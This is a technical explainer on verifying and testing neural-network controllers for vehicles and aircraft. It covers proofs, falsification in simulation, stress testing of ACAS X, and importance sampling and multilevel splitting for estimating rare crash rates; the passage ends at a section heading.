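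Engineers can sometimes prove that a vehicle will settle at its target state without following it through many steps. One set of VNN-COMP problems does this for a small drone using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall as the drone approaches its target. If this quantity falls in a single step from every state in a region, and the drone cannot leave the region, the drone will settle. Two tools solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12.

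Reachability analysis can also be too cautious. It ignores how likely a manoeuvre is, so one improbable pattern of acceleration by the other aircraft is enough for a system to count as unsafe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) raises this objection and calculates probabilities instead. Engineers can compare these with a target rate, but they depend on the probabilities assumed for the manoeuvres.

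### What to prove about a camera image

A property is easy to state when the inputs are distances and speeds, but nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that show a lorry lying on its side. Engineers therefore usually start with a labelled photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer. The proof does not cover a shadow across the lorry, which can change many pixels by far more than 2/255 of the brightness range, or a photograph from another angle, which may have very different pixel values. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the main challenges.

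The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 object-detection properties in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verification tools. Each property required the network to still detect the object with at least one correct box after small changes to the image. The images were only 52 by 52 pixels, and the developers had replaced much of the original network with a far smaller one.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In one set of problems, the generator produces a picture of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the network's estimate of the distance is close to the distance given to the generator. The two best tools found 12 counterexamples and eight proofs in 21 problems. Engineers can use the same method for an aircraft taxiing by camera, with its sideways position and heading as inputs.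 The taxiing problems compared the controller with a simpler approximation. Nine tools solved all 60 problems and proved the property in 59 of them.

With a generator, engineers can state the property in metres and degrees. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to images of an overturned lorry if the generator never produces one.

### Wrong models and rounding errors

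A proof about the whole loop depends on the model of the vehicle. A proof that assumes the motorway car can brake at 6 m/s² does not apply on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s². *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that earlier work typically assumed perfect knowledge of the vehicle's dynamics, and includes measurement errors and disturbances in its own analysis. This helps only if the real errors stay within the assumed limits. In the drone problems, the model is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

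Computers also round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order of its additions, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Verifiers also round numbers in their own calculations. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

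In a set of 50 cruise-control problems in VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools for 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated. The likely reason is a rule that accepts a counterexample if the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, but does not let such a counterexample overturn a proof. Engineers can reduce this problem by proving a stricter property, such as a limit of 1.4 where 1.5 is safe. The network they verify must also be the converted version that runs on the vehicle's computer.

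Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, in a set of problems that its developers had designed to hide counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, and the organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

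### Rare inputs inside the region

Despite these limits, a proof can rule out failures too rare for testing to find. Engineers had previously tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If dangerous inputs made up a billionth of the region, that many random tests would have only a 0.15 per cent chance of including one. A correct proof covers every input in the region, so it rules out even dangerous inputs this rare.

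This could greatly reduce the testing needed. Without a monitor, the controller in the motorway example must miss no more than one obstacle in 250,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 750,000 encounters without a miss. If a proof covered 99.9 per cent of encounters, the controller could miss one obstacle in 250 among the rest and still meet the requirement. Showing that with the same confidence would take only 750 encounters outside the proof, again without a miss. Engineers would also have to show that the proof covers 99.9 per cent of encounters, which would take 3,000 ordinary encounters that all fall within the region it covers. Together, the two tests would support the requirement with at least 90 per cent confidence.

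For obstacle detection by camera, nobody can yet define a region that covers so many encounters, let alone prove that the property holds throughout it. The calculation is more realistic for a controller with a few measured inputs, such as a collision-avoidance network, or for the stopping-distance rule in a runtime monitor.

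## Search for failures in simulation

Nobody can define the set of images that show an overturned lorry, so no verifier can prove that a network will recognise one. Engineers can still search for failures by running the whole vehicle in a simulator and varying the traffic, weather and sensor readings. This search needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it also works for networks too large to verify.

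### The steps of a search

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the search procedure. Engineers first state a safety property, such as never coming within 2 metres of an obstacle. They then choose which disturbances the search may vary, and how far. For the car in the motorway example, these could include the speed and lane changes of other cars, the height of the sun, spray on the camera, errors in the radar readings and a brake that responds late. Next, the engineers define a score that falls as a simulated drive gets closer to breaking the property. An optimiser runs the simulator, compares the scores and proposes new disturbances that should lower the score.

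A search can produce hundreds of failures, many of them alike. Engineers remove the duplicates, group the rest and look for the cause of each group, usually by repeating a failed run with one thing changed. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a tool, ROCAS, that looks for causes by altering software and physical parameters. Suppose the motorway car hits a lorry at dusk. If it also hits the lorry at noon, the light probably did not matter. If it stops in time once engineers replace the network's estimate of the lorry's position with the true position, the problem is in perception, not the braking logic.

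### Scoring a braking manoeuvre

Engineers often write the safety property in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines inequalities with operators such as "always" and "eventually". If *d* is the distance to a stopped lorry in metres, the requirement that the car stay more than 2 metres away for six seconds is

□[0, 6] (*d* > 2),

where the box means "always". The score is called robustness. For a single inequality, as *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) explains, it is the margin, here *d* − 2. For "eventually" it is the largest margin in the interval, and for "always" it is the smallest.

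Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 100 km/h, 90 metres from the lorry. The network takes half a second to react, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Time (seconds) | Distance to lorry (metres) | Margin (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 41.2 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

The smallest margin is 9.8 metres, so the robustness is 9.8. If spray on the camera delays the reaction to 0.8 seconds, the car stops 3.5 metres from the lorry and the robustness falls to 1.5. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, it stops 0.7 metres away and the robustness is −1.3, so the search has found a violation even though the car has not hit anything. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first two runs, so the optimiser would have no evidence from them that more spray brings the car closer to failure.

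Different scores can lead the search to different failures. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) uses time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. In the run above, time to collision falls to its minimum of 2.0 seconds about three seconds after the start, while the car is travelling at more than 40 km/h. The distance score is lowest when the car has stopped.

Robustness can also stay the same while a system moves closer to failure. Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each moment the robustness is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the margins are 2,500 and 50, so the score is 2,500 and a small change in height does not affect it. Engineers can rescale the margins if they know the range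 of each quantity. Because the score consists of minimums and maximums, it can also have kinks and many separate low points. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), this is why most searches use optimisers that do not need to calculate a slope.

### Choosing which runs to simulate

A scenario catalogue is a fixed list of situations that every version of the controller has to handle. Developers compile it from crash reports, recordings of real traffic or systematic combinations of road layouts and manoeuvres. Because the tests stay the same and take little computing time, they are worth repeating after every retraining. A catalogue can also include layouts that random routes would rarely reach. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain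 only two roundabouts. But a catalogue contains only the kinds of situation that its compilers knew about.

Random sampling can find combinations that nobody listed. It needs no score to guide it, and any number of computers can share the work. If a run takes three minutes, a failure that occurs once in 250,000 runs takes one computer about 1.4 years to find on average, but a hundred computers only five days. A failure that occurs once in a billion runs would take the hundred computers 57 years. Random sampling is therefore a sensible first step and a useful check on whether a cleverer method is worth the added complexity. In *Dynasto* (2026), a genetic algorithm that chose the starting conditions for driving scenarios found slightly more failure patterns than random choice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

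Falsification uses an optimiser to lower the score until the property fails. A genetic algorithm, for example, combines disturbances from the runs with the lowest scores. Simulated annealing changes the disturbances at random and usually keeps a change that lowers the score, but sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search can escape a local minimum. Falsification suits short encounters with few disturbances, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. It also suits early development, when a single failure is enough to return a design for revision. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that such methods tend to converge on one failure and miss others.

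A powerful optimiser can nearly always find some failure, such as another car swerving into the vehicle's path at the last moment, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if the vehicle failed, or a penalty proportional to how far the vehicle was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely failure earns the highest total.

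In the motorway example, suppose one crash requires a swerve with a probability of one in a million. Another requires heavy spray, a late lane change and a lorry that brakes sharply. These three events are independent, and each has a probability of one in 20. The second crash therefore has a probability of one in 8,000, so the search ranks it higher, and it is also more useful to fix.

Adaptive stress testing needs a credible model of how likely each disturbance is, and its training can be slow and unreliable. It is most worthwhile for a mature system whose remaining failures are rare, in a field with good data on what normally happens.

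### Stress testing ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance meets both conditions. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. They tested the version for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend, not the neural networks derived from ACAS Xu. The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the adversary controlled only the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine every random event in a run. It could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds.

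The search built a tree of sequences of random-number seeds, which determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. A statistical model based on American radar data supplied the probabilities of their manoeuvres. At each step the search either tried a new seed or reused one that had scored well, with a bonus for seeds it had rarely tried. The pilots obeyed every advisory, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and, at the same time, within 100 feet vertically.

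Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the advice to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. In others, a pilot turned very sharply, manoeuvred against the advice before following it, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Most of the near collisions had several causes. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time.

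In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. In some, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and ACAS X told them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and its developers already knew of this weakness. Under the simulator's probability model, one such encounter was billions of times more likely than one in which an aircraft was caught between two others. Ranking failures by likelihood helps developers decide which to fix first.

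The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They examined 27,000 flight paths from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 near collisions. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. In some of the encounters where only ACAS X failed, it had issued its advice later than TCAS. Late advice reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The developers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then issue more alerts.

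The 18 per cent cannot be read as a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the adversary then chose the pilots' worst plausible moves. In other ways the simulation was easier than real flight, with noiseless sensors and pilots who followed the system's instructions. Lee and colleagues considered most of the scenarios extremely rare in practice. In large sets of ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X had between 17 and 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS.

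### Searching for failures in complete driving systems

In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) searched for failures in complete driving systems in CARLA. Some were end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data directly into driving, and others had separate modules for perception and planning. The tool, Foresee, finds near misses in drives that ended without a collision. It then repeats the few seconds around each one with a small change, such as replacing the nearest vehicle with a faster model or altering its steering.

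The 34,416 simulations produced more than 609 failures, about one in 57 runs. Naziri and colleagues counted only collisions as failures and grouped them into those with other vehicles, pedestrians and roadside objects such as poles. Foresee found more than twice as many failures as a version that chose the moments to repeat at random, and found them 2.5 times as fast. The totals combine end-to-end and modular systems, so they do not show which design is safer.

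Collisions can be a small share of the failures found in simulation. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports that 169 of 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a tool that repeatedly alters driving scenarios, contained at least one failure. Red-light violations occurred in 150 runs, lane departures in 76, collisions in 23 and a stuck vehicle in 10; some runs had more than one of these. People who checked the labels disagreed with the tool's record in 13 of the failed runs and were unsure about 19.

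The kind of failure can point to the cause. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found red-light violations in 19 per cent of one end-to-end network's unsuccessful drives. In one case it drove through a red light after pedestrians had finished crossing. The network may have learned to wait for the pedestrians instead of the light, which could look correct whenever they finish crossing as the light turns green.

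### Crashes that say little about the controller

Some crashes happen only in the simulator. Naziri and colleagues found that vehicles could hit sensors built into CARLA's maps, which acted as invisible objects. They also check that a replacement vehicle fits the gap, so that a longer model does not start the run overlapping another car. But their tool can set any steering angle that the simulator accepts, and real drivers seldom use most of that range at speed.

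In other cases the scenario is possible but the tested car is not to blame. Li and colleagues collected figures from several studies:

| How the other vehicles behaved | Crashes found | Share not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting points, constant speeds | 1,109 | 100% |
| Controlled by AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| Controlled by DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |
| Random starting points, CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 24% |
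| Trained by reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 6–37% |

If a team counted every crash in simulation as a failure of its controller, it could spend most of its time on crashes the controller did not cause. Li and colleagues recommend short scenarios in which the other vehicles have priority and obey the traffic rules, so that any crash is the tested car's fault.

That makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The safety target in the motorway example includes fatal crashes regardless of who caused them, and a careful driver avoids many crashes that would have been someone else's fault. It is therefore better to exclude only the crashes that no controller could have avoided, rather than every crash for which the car was blameless. The motorway car needs 78 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, it would still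 be travelling at 77 km/h on impact. No controller could prevent that collision by braking once the pedestrian had stepped out, although one that had slowed down beforehand might have.

Studies differ in how they judge whether a crash was avoidable. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90 per cent of the last 60 frames. This shows that the car could detect the danger, but not that it had room to stop. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) grades crashes by how hard a reference driver would have had to brake to avoid them. A crash that gentle braking would have prevented is stronger evidence against the controller than one that only an emergency stop would have prevented.

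A simple rule for excluding crashes can remove real failures. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) instructs a language model not to generate crashes in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind. But *Dynasto* found such crashes that were the tested car's fault, because it had pulled in too close in front of the other vehicle. The rule would also exclude the case in which the motorway car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist and a lorry hits it from behind.

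### Duplicates and narrow fixes

An optimiser that has found one failure will often produce many small variations of it. *Dynasto* reduced about 200 unique failures to about 12 patterns for each system it tested. Li and colleagues cite a search that produced 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect the tested car. Counting patterns is more informative than counting crashes, because fixing one of those four might reduce the number of crashes by half or hardly at all, depending on how many variations of it the search had produced.

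Retraining a network on the failures found can also teach it to handle those cases and little else. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven driving models on altered versions of CARLA scenarios and found that they failed to adapt to even small changes. Developers can check for this by leaving whole patterns of failure out of the retraining and then testing the network on them, just as they test a runway detector on runways that it was not trained on. They also need to run the search again on the retrained network, since it may now fail in situations that the first search did not cover.

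### When to stop

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They note that, in each case, either no near collision was possible from the starting point or the search missed it. More computing time makes a miss less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

The proportion of simulated runs that fail cannot be used as an estimate of the crash rate, because it depends on the optimiser. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) reports a collision hit rate of 91 per cent for a search guided by two language models, but this measures how well the search finds collisions, not how often the car would crash. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing does not show that the crash rate is low. To estimate the crash rate, engineers have to know how likely each simulated run is in real traffic, which is the problem that rare-event simulation addresses.

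Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the runs have explored the possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues discuss several, including dispersion and star discrepancy. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread by comparing each region's share of the tests with its share of the total volume. If a quarter of the possible disturbances receives 60 per cent of the tests, the discrepancy is at least 0.35. These measures can show, for example, that a search spent nearly all its time on cars cutting in from the left rather than the right.

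High coverage soon requires too many tests to be practical as the number of disturbances grows. If every possible value of each disturbance must be within 5 per cent of its range from a tested value, engineers need ten tests for one disturbance, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. A search that chooses two disturbances every second for ten seconds has 20 values to choose, so it would need 10²⁰ tests. Engineers can instead measure coverage of the vehicle's states, such as its positions and speeds, but many combinations may be impossible to reach, so the figure may never approach 100 per cent. To get round this, Corso and colleagues describe stopping when additional tests hardly increase coverage, though coverage can also stop growing because the optimiser is stuck.

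Even complete coverage of this kind would leave gaps between the tests. Engineers usually assume that a controller that passes a difficult test will pass easier ones, and that a controller that completes a manoeuvre could also complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that these assumptions did not hold for most of them.

A controller may also pass a simulated test by luck. In one example, the tested car and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they can collide only if their distances from it differ by no more than 10 metres. If a search places the other car at random up to 100 metres ahead of or behind the tested car, nine runs in ten will pass even if the tested car ignores the other one. Those runs count towards coverage but don't test whether the car can avoid a collision.

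No coverage measure includes disturbances that the engineers left out. If the simulator contains no overturned lorries, a search can cover every speed, distance and sun angle and still miss the motorway car's most dangerous failure.

Engineers can set the computing budget in advance, restart the search from different points and stop when it no longer finds new patterns of failure. They can also test the search by planting a known fault, such as a version of the network that ignores obstacles in low sun. If the search does not find that fault within its budget, then finding nothing in the real network is very weak evidence that the network has no such faults.

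## Estimate the failure rate in simulation and judge the simulator

To estimate how often the motorway car would crash, engineers have to simulate traffic, weather and sensor errors as often as they occur in the operating domain, or correct for the difference. The estimate can be wrong because there are too few runs, but engineers can usually calculate how large that error is likely to be. It can also be wrong because the simulator differs from the road, and adding runs does not reduce that error.

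### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to simulate *N* hours of ordinary driving, count the crashes and divide by *N*. If the probability of a crash is *p* per hour, engineers can expect *Np* crashes, give or take about √(*Np*). The relative error ε is therefore about 1/√(*Np*), which gives

*N* ≈ 1/(*p*ε²).

At the motorway car's target rate of 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, estimating the rate to within 10 per cent takes a billion simulated hours, in which about 100 fatal crashes would occur. The 10 per cent is one standard error, so the true rate could easily be 20 per cent higher or lower. A failure-free test needs 30 million hours because it shows only that the rate is below a limit.

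*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors would need 3.8 years to simulate a billion hours of driving. Runs took about 15 times as long when the car drove using rendered camera images.

### Importance sampling

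Importance sampling makes crashes frequent on purpose and then corrects for it. Suppose that a run *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real traffic, but engineers draw their runs from another distribution, *q*(*x*). Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The probability of a crash in real traffic is

Σ *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from *q*, with each crash weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). To estimate it, engineers add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* gives every possible crash some chance of appearing.

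In the earlier example, one run in 8,000 ends in a crash, which requires heavy spray, a late lane change and a sharply braking lorry, each with a probability of one in 20. If engineers raise each probability to one in two, one run in eight ends in a crash. They then weight each crash by (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001, which gives the correct probability, 1/8 × 0.001 = 1/8,000. A thousand such runs give a standard error of about 8 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs for the same precision.

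Engineers can also reuse the same runs when their assumptions change. If new weather records show that heavy spray is twice as common as they thought, they can double the weight of each crash without running new simulations.

In theory, a perfect sampler would produce only crashes, in the same proportions as in real traffic. Every crash would then have the same weight, equal to the probability being estimated, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building this sampler requires already knowing that probability.

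### Choosing the sampler by cross-entropy

The cross-entropy method approaches the perfect sampler in steps. Engineers simulate a batch of ordinary traffic and select the most dangerous runs, typically 1 to 20 per cent of the batch. They adjust the sampler's settings, such as the average speed of the cars behind, to make runs like these more likely. The next batch is more dangerous, and they repeat the process with a stricter definition of danger until many runs produce the event they want to measure. They then draw a fresh set of runs to calculate the estimate.

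O'Kelly and colleagues used this sampling method to estimate how often a simulated car, driving among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of Californian interstate, would have a time to collision below 0.14 seconds. The sampler could vary the cars' starting positions and speeds, as well as 404 weights of the network that drove the surrounding cars. It learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind it 20 per cent faster.

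| Method | Runs | Estimate per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

With equal numbers of runs, the cross-entropy estimate had a smaller error than plain sampling. But the cross-entropy method had used another 500,000 runs to find its sampler. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The cross-entropy method did better on a second controller, which drove by camera. It took only 20,000 runs to find a sampler, and its standard error was less than half what plain sampling would have had with the same total number of runs.

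The paper's main result is that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling, a modest gain for such a rare target. Even the event in the table occurred about 6,000 times as often as the motorway target allows fatal crashes over the same two kilometres.

For a looser threshold of 0.19 seconds, the long plain run gave 1,330 events per million, with a standard error of 32, while the cross-entropy estimate was 1,080, with a standard error of 95. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors. It may be due to chance, but a sampler tuned to the most extreme events could also have undersampled some of the milder ones.

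### How a poor sampler gives a confident underestimate

Suppose the motorway car also crashes in one run in 1,000 because low sun hides a stationary lorry. The engineers do not know this. Their sampler concentrates on dark, wet weather, where it found the first kind of crash, and produces the low-sun crash in only one run in 100,000.

There is a 99 per cent chance that a thousand runs include no low-sun crash. The engineers then report a probability of one in 8,000 with a standard error of 8 per cent, although the true probability is nine times as high. The calculated error is small because it reflects only the crashes in the sample. In the other 1 per cent of cases, a low-sun crash appears, with an average weight of 100, and raises the estimate to about one in ten. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but engineers who use it once will probably get an estimate that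 is far too low.

One safeguard is to draw every tenth run from ordinary traffic. No weight can then exceed 10, which limits how much a single crash can distort the result. But a thousand runs would include only 100 ordinary ones, which would still have a 90 per cent chance of missing the low-sun crash. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it would require about 30,000 runs.

Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, first look for all the regions where failures occur, then fit the sampler to them with a constraint that keeps the variance of the estimate finite. They acknowledge that a finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of runs. In practice, engineers can check the method by comparing its estimate with that of plain sampling for an event common enough to measure both ways, and by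 repeating the search from different starting points.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the traffic model unchanged. Engineers define a series of levels between ordinary driving and a crash, such as smaller and smaller gaps to an obstacle. They simulate a batch of one-hour drives and keep the 10% that came closest to crashing. They return each of these drives to the moment it crossed the first level, make ten copies, and continue each copy with new random events. They repeat this procedure for each later level. If one run in ten passes at each of seven stages, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

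With *n* independent runs in a stage, the relative variance of the measured fraction is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*. For seven independent stages, the relative variances add up to about 63/*n*. A relative error of 10 per cent means a relative variance of 0.01, so each stage needs 6,300 runs. The seven stages together need about 44,000 runs, compared with a billion under plain sampling.

Real runs do not meet these ideal conditions. Only 630 runs survive the first stage, and their 6,300 copies share those runs' histories. After seven stages, most of the crashes may descend from a handful of early drives with the same weather and lorry, so they provide much less evidence than 6,300 independent runs. The copies also need new random events to differ. If the simulator picks random values, such as the time of day, only at the start of a drive, all copies of a run will do the same thing.

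The levels can be misleading too. A car that reacts late to a lorry passes through smaller and smaller gaps before the crash, but a car that never detects the lorry drives normally until it is 90 metres away and hits it about three seconds later. Until then, its score is no worse than any other car's, and the first stage may discard the drive. The distance at which the network first detects each obstacle might be a better score for this kind of crash. But engineers have to know about the problem to choose that score, and another failure may need a different one.

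### Long drives and the curse of rarity

The weights in importance sampling become unreliable over long drives, because a run's weight is the product of *p*/*q* for every random choice in it. Suppose a simulation takes ten steps a second, and the sampler raises the probability of one manoeuvre at each step from 1 to 2 per cent. After one second, most weights are still close to 1. After 100 seconds, a few runs have most of the total weight, and by a common rule of thumb 1,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as six unweighted runs would.

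One way to limit this is to alter the traffic only in situations that could lead to a failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* lets the sampler's choice at each step depend on the current situation, and reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four test systems. But the sampler first has to learn which situations could lead to a failure, and ordinary driving contains very few of them.

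Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain that driving involves so many variables, and danger is so rare, that nearly all the data contain no information about danger. A neural network learns by averaging many small corrections, one for each example. If only one example in 10 million is relevant, the others add noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that including the irrelevant examples makes the variance of the average at least 10 million times as large. A safer car makes the problem worse because it produces even fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

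Liu and Feng argue that rarity alone causes the difficulty, whether or not the failures have a long tail. This is consistent with Koopman's concern about heavy tails, which was whether fixing the failures found in testing would remove most of the risk. A car with a single kind of rare failure would be easy to fix once it had failed, but its failure rate would still be hard to measure.

### Dense reinforcement learning

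*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a method that trains an adversary, a neural network controlling the surrounding cars, only on dangerous moments. Before each training step, the method deletes the moments at which no crash is likely in the next second or so and joins up the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The adversary then learned to cause crashes, while one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

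When the goal is to estimate a crash rate, the adversary controls only the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a given moment. The other cars follow the traffic model, so they do not affect the weights. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Simulated route | Plain sampling | With the adversary | Speed-up |
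|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 4 kilometres | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

These figures leave out the runs that trained the adversary. However, Feng and colleagues reused the same adversary on a second driving model without retraining, and testing was still about a thousand times faster than plain sampling, so one trained adversary can be used for several tests.

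They also checked the 400-metre result against 234 million plain runs, and the crash rates, types and severities agreed. At the measured rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could have revealed a large error but not one of 10 or 20 per cent. An early version of the adversary learned from data it generated itself and produced an estimate that was far too low. Its crash rate had risen during training, which looked like progress. Collecting the training data with a fixed procedure solved the problem.

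Feng and colleagues then tried the method with a real car on two test tracks in Michigan. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and a simulator added virtual traffic around it. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that plain sampling would need 25 million and 21 million tests to reach the same precision. That is a speed-up of about 100,000, but it can't be checked directly because 25 million track tests are too many to run. The car's sensors had no real traffic to detect, so the tests could not measure how often the car overlooks another vehicle. The study varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, not the weather.

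### Methods tested on language models

Several newer methods come from research on language models, where the rare event is a harmful answer. Multilevel splitting usually relies on levels that experts design by hand, which *SCARCE* (2026) identifies as the bottleneck. It learns the levels from a model's internal signals instead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged, and shows that the same runs can give unbiased estimates for other rare events chosen afterwards. For a car, this could mean estimating the rate of high-speed crashes from runs intended to measure all crashes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests importance sampling on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compares the results with a separate estimate of each probability.

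Researchers know *p* for a language model because it gives the exact probability of each word it could produce, but for a car they have to get *p* from a model of road traffic, which may be wrong.

### When the simulator lacks a hazard

Suppose a simulator estimates that the motorway car has 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, but it omits a hazard that causes another 10⁻⁶ per hour on real motorways. The true rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, eleven times the estimate. Running more simulations reduces the statistical uncertainty around 10⁻⁷ but does not correct this error.

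Errors in the frequency of known events can be just as serious, because they multiply. If spray, a late lane change and sharp braking each occur in one run in 10 instead of one in 20, and are independent, a crash that requires all three happens in one run in 1,000 instead of one in 8,000. It happens more often still if the events tend to occur together, for instance because drivers brake more sharply in spray.

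Real driving can reveal a hazard that engineers failed to list, but slowly. A hazard that causes one crash per million hours has a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one crash in 3 million hours. The motorway car's fault tree reserves 10⁻⁸ per hour for unlisted hazards, and showing that they stay within this reserve would take 300 million hours without such a crash. Simulation cannot replace those hours, because engineers cannot simulate a hazard they have not thought of.

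### Checking the simulated road users

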